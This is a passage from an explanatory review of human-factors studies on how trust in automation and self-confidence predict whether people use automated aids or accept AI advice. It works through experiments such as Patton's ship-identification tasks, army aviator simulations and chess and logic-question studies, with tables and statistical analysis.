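| 5 | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 63% |

The dissertation also gives an overall rate of use of 67%, but the four levels had equal numbers of trials and average 57%.

Use of the aid rose steadily with difficulty. The difference across all four levels was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the difference between 5 and 20 ships was (p = 0.03). This is modest evidence, because comparing only the two extremes makes a significant result easier to find. By the end of a trial, the aid had highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% with 20. Trust alone is unlikely to explain why people used the aid more as it became less accurate, but the increase makes sense if they noticed that their own accuracy was falling too. Patton collected ratings only once, at the end, so she could not check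 whether self-confidence fell as the number of ships rose.

The people who needed the aid most did not use it the most. Use had almost no correlation with accuracy by hand (0.007) and a correlation of only 0.20 with the improvement a person had achieved with the aid. Participants learned after each trial whether they were right, but not whether they or the aid had made the mistake.

Even with the aid switched on, people may not benefit from it fully. Patton, Wickens and Smith (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested a similar task in which people did not have to decide whether to switch the aid on. Participants often followed its advice, which made them faster and more accurate, but they still performed below what was possible. Telling them why the aid had highlighted a ship made little difference.

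### Two, 15 and 28 ships

Patton designed the third experiment to separate how difficult a task is from how difficult it feels. She recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of 86. One group began with two ships and the other with 28, and both then moved on to 15. She expected 15 ships to feel harder after two than after 28.

This did not happen. The groups rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97 and 4.15 out of 5, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In her tables, 70% of choices at 15 ships favoured the aid in the group that started with two ships, compared with 83% in the other group. Her text gives 73% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. Because the starting number did not change how difficult the task felt, the experiment could not test whether perceived difficulty affects use of the aid. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported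 Task* (2025) also starts from the suspicion that people choose badly because they misjudge difficulty.

The experiment was more informative about real changes in difficulty. Everyone made choices with 15 ships, 41 people also made them with two ships, and the other 45 also made them with 28.

| Average | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
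| Trust (1–5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Trust-confidence difference | −0.11 | +0.91 | +1.18 |
| Chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

(The text has self-confidence at 2.31 for 28 ships, which fits the reported difference better.)

As the number of ships rose from two to 15, trust hardly changed, self-confidence fell by almost a point, and use of the automation rose by 33 percentage points. The trust ratings alone would not have predicted that rise. From 15 to 28 ships, self-confidence and use both changed little.

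With two ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence was close to zero and use was close to 50%, as a literal reading of the claim predicts. But use was slightly above 50% both among the warehouse students, whose difference was about −1, and in the second experiment, where the difference was about +0.6. The point at which people are equally likely to choose either option evidently depends on the task, the aid and the wording of the questions.

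People may use automation more on harder tasks and still not use it enough. *Leaving money on the table* found that people with a diagnostic aid fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the task was hardest.

### Trust and self-confidence with separate weights

Patton's second and third experiments also allow a test of the subtraction itself. These are the correlations with use in her tables:

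| | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust-confidence difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Third experiment, overall | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| With 2 ships | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| With 15 ships | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| With 28 ships | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

The table for the second experiment marks the correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 as significant, but the text gives p-values of 0.08 and 0.06. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

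Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains. In the third experiment, the difference between trust and self-confidence explained about 10% of the variation in use, compared with 8% for self-confidence alone and little more than 1% for trust alone. In the second experiment, the difference explained barely more than trust alone. Its main advantage is consistency, since its correlation with use was similar in both experiments, while the better single predictor changed from trust in the second to self-confidence in the third.

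The difference between trust and self-confidence adds no information to the two ratings. Its correlation with use depends only on how each rating correlates with use, how widely each varies and how they correlate with each other. Calculating it this way reproduces Patton's 0.27 for the second experiment. For the third, it gives about 0.12 for two ships, matching her text, and about 0.25 for 15 ships.

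Because of this, a correlation with the difference does not show that people compare the two ratings. *Enhanced versus simply positive* describes the same problem in research on people who overrate themselves. Researchers who subtract someone's actual ability from their self-rating can easily mistake the effects of a high self-rating for the effects of an inflated one. The solution is to give each measure its own weight and check that both weights meet certain conditions. For trust and self-confidence, the analysis should at least show that trust raises use when self-confidence stays the same, and that self-confidence lowers use when trust stays the same.

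Patton fitted a model of this kind to the third experiment:

log-odds of use = constant + b × trust − c × self-confidence + other terms

The odds are the chance of using the aid divided by the chance of not using it. Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that their weights, b for trust and c for self-confidence, are equal. When the other terms were people's ratings of workload and difficulty, Patton estimated b at 0.39 and c at 0.53, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.14. A one-point rise in trust multiplied the odds of use by about 1.5, and a one-point fall in self-confidence multiplied them by about 1.7. Both weights have the expected sign, and the gap between them is well within the margin of error, so equal weights are a reasonable approximation here.

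When Patton added the number of ships to the model, trust no longer had a significant effect, while self-confidence and the number of ships both did. In a model with only those two, each extra ship added 0.06 to the log-odds of using the automation, and each point of self-confidence subtracted 0.36. If use starts at 45% with two ships, adding 13 ships and lowering self-confidence by 0.94 points would raise it to about 71%, not far below the 78% that Patton observed. Self-confidence accounts for less than a third of that predicted rise. Difficulty seems to encourage people to use automation in some way that a general confidence rating doesn't measure, perhaps because more ships make the task more tiring even for someone who expects to get it right.

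### The easiest condition

With two ships, the correlation between the trust-confidence difference and use almost vanished. Self-confidence still had a correlation of −0.30 with use, the strongest in any condition. But the correlation between trust and use had changed sign, so people who trusted the aid more used it slightly less. Subtracting self-confidence from trust therefore made the two effects offset each other. With separate weights, the two ratings would explain about 9% of the variation in use, compared with about 1% at best for the difference, though some of that gain comes from fitting an extra weight to data from 41 people.

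This could be partly chance, because with so few people a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.26 to 0.35, which includes the overall figure of 0.32. Patton also tested whether the effect of the difference depended on how difficult people found the task, and the result was not significant.

However, another of her results suggests a reason for the pattern. Trust mattered less as self-confidence rose (the interaction was significant, at −0.40). With invented starting values, for example, one more point of trust might double the odds of use for someone with a self-confidence of 2 but make no difference for someone with a self-confidence of 4. People who expect to find the hostile ship easily have little reason to care how good the aid is. Trust had its highest correlation with use in the 28-ship condition, where people had to decide whether the aid was worth having.

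The simple difference cannot represent this, because it gives the same prediction for someone who rates trust 5 and self-confidence 4 as for someone who rates them 2 and 1. Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, instead recommends polynomial regression, which gives each rating its own weight and can also include the ratings' squares and product.

Williams and colleagues found the opposite interaction in their penguin game, where trust guided the choice mainly among self-confident people. Patton's result has a firmer basis in one respect, because she used the ratings directly instead of inferring hidden states. But neither interaction has enough support to build into a design, and a designer who relied on the wrong one would try to raise trust in the people least likely to respond.

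### How much the measurement error matters

Patton was concerned that subtracting one rating from the other would combine the errors in both. Edwards (1994) argues that difference scores tend to be unreliable when the two measures are positively correlated and each is only modestly reliable, and that these conditions are common in research. He also accepts that researchers should check reliability in each study.

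Patton's data allow a rough check. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error. If two ratings vary equally widely, the reliability of their difference is:

(average reliability of the two ratings − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

The formula includes the correlation because subtracting one rating from the other removes what they share but leaves their errors. Patton's four trust questions had a reliability of 0.87. She asked only one question about self-confidence, but the answers correlated at 0.89 with those to her self-efficacy question, which was nearly the same. The average reliability was therefore about 0.88. The spread of the ratings implies that trust and self-confidence correlated at about 0.06 with 15 ships and 0.50 with two. With these numbers, the formula gives a reliability for the difference of about 0.87 with 15 ships and 0.76 with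 two.

Error of that size weakens a correlation only slightly. Without it, the overall correlation of 0.32 would rise to between 0.34 and 0.37, and the difference between trust and self-confidence would explain at most 14% of the variation in use. These reliability estimates may be too high, since people answered all the questions in one sitting and might have answered differently the next day. Use is also a noisy measure, because each block contained only five choices. Even so, errors in the ratings are unlikely to account for most of the 90% of the variation that the difference leaves unexplained.

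Asking people directly who was better at the task did not improve the prediction of use. The averaged answers to Patton's two comparison questions correlated with use at 0.24, accounting for about 6% of the variation. If subtraction had added a lot of noise, the direct comparison should have predicted use better than the difference did. Perhaps people's trust reflects more than how accurate they think the aid is, or perhaps five questions measure attitudes better than two. The gap between 0.24 and 0.32 is also small for a sample of 86 people.

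Much of the remaining variation probably has little to do with trust or self-confidence. Patton gives the example of drivers who switch on a car's automation to eat breakfast or put on make-up, though they may be entirely confident in their driving. In her experiments, people who switched on the aid got no free time, so these reasons had little chance to affect their choices.

### Whether the choice shaped the ratings

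Patton collected the ratings after people had chosen, so their choices may have influenced the ratings. She cites a 1989 paper in which Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied human control of machines, argued that depending on automation raises trust because people want to trust what they depend on.

Suppose everyone rates both trust and self-confidence at 3 and tosses a coin to decide whether to use the aid. Trust rises to 3.5 among those who use the aid, because they see it succeed, and self-confidence rises to 3.5 among those who work by hand, because they get more practice. If a researcher asks for ratings at this point, trust minus self-confidence will be +0.5 for everyone who used the aid and −0.5 for everyone who did not. The ratings would match the choices perfectly, even though the coin toss determined every choice.

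Something like this could have happened in the warehouse. Students who chose the prompt once trusted it more than those who never chose it, but no less than those who chose it twice. Low trust may have kept people from trying the prompt, or one extra block with it may have been enough to raise their trust. But every student had already worked with the prompt before choosing, so another block should not have taught them much, which counts against the second explanation.

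Patton's data could help show whether the ratings are more than a by-product of use. The warehouse students gave their first ratings before they made their second choice, and participants in the third experiment gave two sets of ratings before their final block of choices. The ratings would be more than a by-product if earlier ratings predicted later choices among people who had previously made the same choice. That result would not rule out a lasting preference for automation that affects both ratings and choices.

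It would also help to require people to use the automation and measure how their attitudes change. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, used compulsory practice for a different purpose. They made people rely heavily on the aid in the ship task and gather plenty of evidence before answering, then let them choose. People then used the aid less than they had been required to, but did better than on trials without it. Repeating this procedure with a comparison group that worked by hand, and with ratings of trust and self-confidence before and after the compulsory stage, would show how far use changes those attitudes.

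To find out whether trust and self-confidence affect use, an experimenter has to change each one separately and at random. Some participants could see the aid's best results and others its worst. Independently, some could see their own best practice trials and others their worst. Everyone would then choose whether to use the same aid for the same task. De Vries and colleagues came close to this design by varying the errors in each mode of route planning, but those errors also changed how well each mode worked, whereas selected feedback would change only what people believed.

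The possible explanations lead to different results. These invented figures show the percentage of people who would choose the aid:

| If this is true | Neither raised | Trust raised | Self-confidence raised | Both raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People subtract one from the other | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Only self-confidence matters | 50% | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Trust matters less to confident people | 50% | 65% | 35% | 40% |
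| Ratings only reflect past use | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The group with both attitudes raised is the most useful, because if reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, equal increases in the two should cancel out. The experimenter would need to confirm that the feedback had changed only the intended attitudes, since Patton's attempt to change perceived difficulty failed. Asking only half of the participants for ratings before they choose would provide this check and also show whether the questions affect the choice.

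## How weakly trust scores alone predict use

In Patton's third experiment, trust explained little more than 1% of the variation in how often people used the aid. Results like this are common. Her dissertation opens with a review of studies that measured both trust and use, and the average correlation across those studies was only about 0.15.

### Twenty-five correlations

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual conference. She included only studies whose researchers asked people about their trust and separately recorded whether they turned the automation on or agreed with it. She excluded studies that reported only people's accuracy, and had to leave out many others because they lacked the statistics she needed.

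She drew 25 correlations from ten papers. She puts their weighted average at 0.15, which means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in use. She also gives the average as 0.13 and, in a later chapter, as 0.11. The simple average of the correlations in her table is 0.145, and weighting them by sample size gives 0.165. Trust's share of the variation is between 1% and 3% by any of these figures, so the discrepancies hardly matter.

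A correlation of 0.15 is little help in predicting what a particular person will do. Suppose a manager picks two operators at random and bets that the one who trusts the automation more also uses it more. If both measures follow a bell curve, she will win about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and both extremes come from small samples. The 0.71 is from six operators in Muir and Moray's second experiment, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Their other correlation, also from six operators, is −0.16. The −0.23 is from the 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment.

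But small samples do not explain all of the disagreement. One correlation of −0.22 comes from 98 people and another of 0.44 from 120, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The correlation between trust and use probably varies between situations, which cannot be seen from an average of 0.15.

The average also depends heavily on a 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, which supplied five of the 25 correlations and about half of the total weight. Without it, the weighted average falls to 0.10. Including unreported results could lower the average further. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer gave no figure for their non-significant correlation with red cues, so Patton could include only the one for green cues.

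Patton and Wickens later published a version of the review in a journal and again found a low average correlation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise that version as finding no significant correlation across people. They also ran two experiments in which people steered a ship to avoid collisions, using advice from an aid that was right about 87% of the time. They describe the correlations between trust and following the advice as relatively low, but they had predicted only that trust would explain less than half of the variation, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.7.

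Trust may be more closely related to how much people monitor the automation than to how much they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, after excluding a study in which people had to click to see more information. She suggests that monitoring may be a better behavioural sign of trust than use. But this average comes from three correlations, two of them apparently from the same 35 people and the third from six plant operators.

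### Seventeen army aviators

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience with automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory issued the study as its first technical report of 2026.

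The aviators completed four flight simulation trials of about five minutes each. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks. Aviators could turn it on whenever they liked, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a set level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

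Before the first trial, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation, or trait trust. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system, or state trust. Ranes and colleagues then tested whether either score predicted three kinds of behaviour. These are the p-values, for which the usual threshold of significance is 0.05:

| Behaviour | Trait trust | State trust |
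|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automation on | above 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| Turning it on without a prompt | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Accepting a prompt | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Neither kind of trust predicted any of the three behaviours. Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (p = 0.047), so the questionnaires were measuring more than noise.

The task mattered much more. The 17 aviators each completed four trials, so they had 68 opportunities in total to automate each task. They turned on the automation without a prompt 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring systems. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no significant difference to how much they used it, perhaps because five minutes was too short for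 them to notice the difference in reliability.

A single trust score for each trial could not have predicted these differences between tasks. An aviator who trusts the automation to track a target but not to handle the radio has to give one set of answers for both. Lee and See's distinction between trust in a whole system and trust in one of its functions applies here, and separate ratings for the four tasks might have predicted use better.

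The study was also too small to rule out a weak relationship. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.15. The repeated trials add some information, but the results are as compatible with Patton's average as with zero.

Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how confident they were in doing each task by hand. An aviator with 2,200 flight hours might trust the tracking automation and still prefer to track the target herself. If the aviators were comparing their trust with their self-confidence, the trust scores measured only one of the two.

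### What the missing self-confidence can explain

It is possible to calculate how weak the correlation between trust and use should be if people follow the claim exactly but researchers measure only trust. Suppose trust (T) and self-confidence (S) vary equally widely, so that both have the same variance v, and they correlate with each other at r. Then:

covariance of T with (T − S) = v − rv = v(1 − r)

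variance of (T − S) = v + v − 2rv = 2v(1 − r)

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

correlation of T with (T − S) = v(1 − r) / √(v × 2v(1 − r)) = √((1 − r) / 2)

If use depends only on the trust-confidence difference and rises in proportion to it, this is also the correlation between trust and use. The middle column below shows its value for three levels of r. The last column shows the correlation between trust and use if the difference correlates with use at only 0.32, as in Patton's third experiment, and everything else that affects use is unrelated to trust.

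| Correlation between trust and self-confidence | Trust and use, if the difference fully determines use | Trust and use, if the difference correlates with use at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Omitting self-confidence weakens the correlation between trust and use more when people with higher trust in the automation also tend to have higher self-confidence. Subtracting self-confidence from trust then cancels much of that extra trust, so a high trust score is a poor guide to the difference between the two ratings.

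But the correlations in the middle column are all far above 0.15. They would fall that low only if trust and self-confidence correlated at about 0.96, so that people gave almost the same answer to both questions. In Patton's third experiment, trust and self-confidence correlated at only about 0.06 with 15 ships and 0.50 with two.

The calculation depends on the two ratings varying equally. If they correlate at 0.5 but self-confidence varies 1.6 times as widely as trust, the correlation between trust and the difference falls to about 0.14. Self-confidence might vary more widely if everyone used the same aid but some were experts and others beginners. A weak correlation between trust and use in a single study is therefore not enough to reject the claim.

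The last column of the table is a more realistic guide, because it starts from how well the difference predicted use. At the correlations in Patton's data, it implies that trust alone should correlate with use at between 0.16 and 0.22, compared with the 0.12 she found. Leaving out self-confidence can account for most of the drop from 0.32 to 0.12. It doesn't explain why the difference itself reached only 0.32, which is low because the two ratings leave out most of what determines use.

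Comparing trust in two advisers can also fail to predict reliance, because it leaves out people's confidence in their own judgement. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The researchers tested whether relative trust in the two advisers, or relative liking for them, predicted whose advice people followed. Among those who used advice at all, people who liked the automation more than the person shifted towards its advice during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither measure significantly predicted whose advice they followed. Many participants underused both advisers, presumably because they preferred their own judgement.

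### Narrow ranges, noisy scores and different people

Weak correlations between questionnaires and behaviour are common in psychology. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for questionnaires and behavioural tests meant to measure the same trait, such as self-control or empathy. Trust and use are supposed to be different things, so there is even less reason to expect them to correlate strongly.

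One cause is that people in an experiment may not differ much, which makes a measure less reliable, as Dang and colleagues point out. If the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 1, differences between people account for four-fifths of the total variance, so the reliability is 0.8. If the variance between people is only 1, the reliability falls to 0.5, even though the measurement is just as precise. Many automation experiments give everyone the same aid, which removes a major reason for people to differ in trust. Use can also vary little, as when Patton's participants chose the aid 83% of the time with 28 ships.

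Low reliability then weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust × reliability of use)

Patton's trust questions had a reliability of 0.87. If her measure of use had a reliability of only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.23 would appear as 0.15. Correcting for this would raise the share of variation in use that trust explains from about 2% to 5%, so measurement error probably contributes less to the weak correlation than the many other influences on use do.

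Comparing people can also hide how one person's behavior changes over time. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people's snacking varied with how well they had just done on a test of self-control, but people who did better on the test overall did not snack less than others. Trust and use could follow the same pattern, as in the earlier example of two plant operators.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, followed 40 drivers through several drives in a simulator. The car drove itself, but drivers could take over at any time. The first drive was in good weather. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and drivers believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. During this second drive, they reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more closely.

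Trust and use therefore moved in the same direction within the same group. But everyone did the safer drive first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. Drivers may also have taken over because the conditions were dangerous, whatever they thought of the automation. In a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust dropped immediately and recovered gradually, whereas drivers stopped their extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended. Shortly after a failure, drivers therefore still trusted the car less but were no longer watching it more closely.

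Pooling groups of people can even reverse the correlation between trust and use. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice. Yet the correlation was negative within each group: −0.35 among people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 among those who received an explanation of its verdict, and −0.35 among those who received no explanation. Such a reversal requires large differences between the groups' averages. A group that trusts the AI more and also follows it more than the others raises the overall correlation, even if the most trusting people within that group follow the advice least.

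A better test would match each decision with the person's trust at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people's general propensity to trust had not predicted their reliance on AI in earlier work. Its first experiment instead uses people's trust rating from the end of the previous problem to predict whether they will switch to the AI's answer when it contradicts their own. Adding a self-confidence rating at the same point would make it possible to test whether trust relative to self-confidence predicts reliance.

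### Trust as a link between reliability and use

Trust scores only weakly predict who will use automation, but trust may still help explain why people use reliable automation more. In the studies Patton reviewed that varied reliability, trust and use rose and fell together. She also cites several mediation analyses, the method de Vries and colleagues used with their route planner, in which trust seemed to account for part of the effect of reliability on use.

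Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust about twice as fast as it raised use, which is compatible with a correlation of 0.15 between trust and use. Suppose an improvement to an aid raises trust by one standard deviation and use by half of one. If each standard deviation of trust adds 0.15 standard deviations of use, trust accounts for 0.15 of the 0.5, or 30% of the effect. The other 70% must have another cause, and people might, for instance, follow a better aid more often simply because its answers more often look right.

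An engineer who makes an aid more reliable can therefore expect average trust and average use to rise, but still cannot tell from one operator's trust score whether that operator will use the aid.

The evidence for mediation is mixed. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people do a flight task while a second system signalled problems. The system was right 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. More false alarms made people less likely to act on an alarm, and trust partly mediated this effect. More misses made people less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm, but the evidence favoured trust playing no role in this effect.

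Chancey and Handley propose that trust mediates the effect only when people face an obvious choice and have something to lose. People have to decide how to respond to an alarm, but they can easily go along with silence without deciding anything. The results partly support the point about risk, since some components of trust played a role only in the high-risk group.

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues found that people followed the ship aid's advice less on harder problems, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They attributed this to the aid making more errors on those problems, which lowered trust. Low trust seems to have discouraged people from using the aid when they might have needed it most. Lower self-confidence on hard problems would normally make people rely on the aid more, because they have less reason to prefer their own answers.

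Reliability can also change use without any measurable change in trust, as it did in the colour-judgement experiment by Holland and colleagues.

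## Overconfidence and underconfidence when people take AI advice

People can sensibly decide whose answer to use by comparing their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves, but this can lead to the worse choice if either belief is wrong. Most attempts to improve how people use AI advice try to correct their beliefs about the AI. Fewer studies examine what happens when people misjudge themselves.

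### How misjudging oneself costs correct answers

Suppose Anna and Ben each make 100 decisions with an aid available. Both know exactly how accurate their aid is, and both follow either the aid or their own judgment, whichever they expect to be right more often.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the aid | 70 | 80 |
| Expects to be right without the aid | 85 | 60 |
| Aid is right | 80 | 70 |
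| Choice | Works alone | Follows the aid |
| Correct answers | 70 | 70 |
| Correct answers with the other choice | 80 | 80 |

Anna is overconfident and rejects an aid that is more accurate than she is, while Ben is underconfident and follows one that is less accurate than he is. Each gets 10 fewer answers right than they would have with the opposite choice, even though both chose sensibly given what they believed.

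Their trust in the aid is already accurate, so changing either choice by changing their trust would mean giving them a false belief about the aid. Showing them their own scores would be enough to change either choice.

The number of correct answers lost does not grow steadily with the size of the misjudgement. If Anna expected to be right 79 times, she would be overconfident by 9 but would still follow the aid, which is right 80 times, and lose nothing. If she expected 81 or 99, she would lose the same 10 answers. Her overconfidence matters only if it changes which option looks better to her, so a study showing that people are badly calibrated does not by itself show that they lose anything.

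### Confidence in oneself or in the AI

Schaffer and colleagues, in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, compared people's self-reported familiarity with a task to their actual ability at it. The 529 participants played a game about sharing a restaurant bill, with recommendations from an automated "Dining Guru". People who considered themselves very familiar with the task relied on the assistant less, although their higher trust in it would have predicted more reliance.

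Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, tracked people's confidence in themselves and in an AI as the AI got better or worse. They describe the procedure in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022). One hundred participants each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, learned how good it was, and then rated both kinds of confidence. The AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% during the experiment for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

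In a chess study by Chong and colleagues, players' self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggestions, while their confidence in the AI did not. Players also tended to blame themselves for the AI's mistakes. For example, a player who doubts her own move might take a bad suggestion and then learn that her final move was poor. If she concludes that she is bad at chess, she will be more willing to take the next suggestion, which is probably bad too. The researchers call this a vicious cycle. The feedback may have contributed to it, because it covered only the final move and didn't show players that their first idea had been better.

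The chess result, that only self-confidence mattered, has not held everywhere. If it had, subtracting self-confidence from trust would only add noise to the prediction. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related experiment in which people designed a truss, a framework of bars that should be strong for its weight. Confidence in the AI made people more likely to accept its suggestions, and self-confidence made them less likely to, as the claim predicts. Biswas and colleagues also found that both mattered.

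Biswas and colleagues' participants had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so their general opinion of the AI may have influenced them more than such opinions influenced the chess players. But this difference does not explain the truss experiment, because the designers could examine each suggestion before deciding.

Newer work supports the link between self-confidence and rejecting advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. If someone with a confidence of 3 had a 50% chance of switching to the AI's answer, the chance would fall to about 37% at a confidence of 4 and 25% at 5. In the same experiment, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate.

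### People who overestimate their scores

In the chess study, doubt led people to follow bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examines whether people reject good advice because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did.

In one study, 249 participants answered difficult multiple-choice logic questions. They chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score.

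| First set of questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer much less often. They got 45% right, but would have got 67% if they had always accepted its answer. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the three groups, so trust ratings would not have identified who would neglect its advice.

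However, the way He and colleagues formed the groups could produce much of this pattern. Suppose everyone estimates a score of 4 out of 6. Anyone who scores 3 counts as overestimating, and anyone who scores 5 counts as underestimating. Since the AI was usually right, people who rejected its advice would be more likely to score 3. Their low reliance would then put them in the overestimating group, even if they were no more confident than anyone else.

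In the last row of the table, people who overestimated their scores were the worst at resisting wrong advice. This also fits poorly with simple overconfidence, because people who cling to their own answers should be good at resisting wrong advice.

He and colleagues tried to correct people's self-assessment with a four-question tutorial that showed participants why any wrong answer they gave was wrong and why the correct one was right. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated their score improved from 46% to 51% correct, which was not a significant change, but those who had underestimated it fell from 73% to 55%.

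He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators overconfident, or that it put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. The AI was right on only two of the four tutorial questions, so they had some reason to think less of it. But chance could also explain the changes. People who score unusually high or low on six questions will tend to score closer to average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The before-and-after analysis left out the participants who had no tutorial, whose change from one set to the next would show how much of the fall was due to chance. On the second set as a whole, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy.

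### Matching confidence to each answer

Knowing which of one's answers to doubt is more useful than estimating one's overall score. Suppose Anna gets 45 of 50 easy cases right and 25 of 50 hard ones, while the aid gets 40 of each. She would get 80 right by always following the aid, but 85 by following it only on the hard cases. To do this, she has to feel more confident about her answers to the easy cases than to the hard ones.

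Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore compared confidence with correctness on each decision. They call the two matched if someone is confident and right, or unconfident and wrong. Someone who is confident and wrong is overconfident about that decision, and someone who is unconfident and right is underconfident. If people keep answers they feel sure of and change the others when an AI disagrees, a mismatch leads straight to an error on any yes-or-no question:

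| First answer | Confidence | Response when the AI disagrees | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Keeps own answer | Right |
| Right | Low | Switches | Wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | High | Keeps own answer | Wrong (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | Low | Switches | Right |

People do not follow this rule strictly, so Ma and colleagues tested how often mismatches between confidence and correctness led to errors. Ninety-four participants guessed whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. They gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, they made more errors if their confidence did not match the correctness of their first answer. The error rate was especially high when the AI's confidence was also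 mismatched.

To measure each person's calibration across all 20 decisions, Ma and colleagues used expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If someone gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets seven right, the gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 10 percentage points. If she gives ten more answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, the gap is 30 points. Her calibration error across all twenty answers is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 points.

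People with larger calibration errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). These correlations probably overstate the effect of miscalibration, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as either under-reliance or over-reliance. Someone who answered wrongly before seeing the AI make the same mistake counted as over-relying on it. People who are bad at guessing incomes would therefore score badly on calibration, under-reliance and over-reliance.

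Fifty of the participants saw how confident the AI was in each answer, and the other 44 did not. Seeing the AI's confidence did not improve participants' accuracy or their own calibration. It reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, perhaps because it reminded people that the AI could be wrong.

### Three ways to improve calibration

Ma and colleagues next tried three methods of improving calibration, without any AI advice. They assigned 241 people to one of the methods or to a control group.

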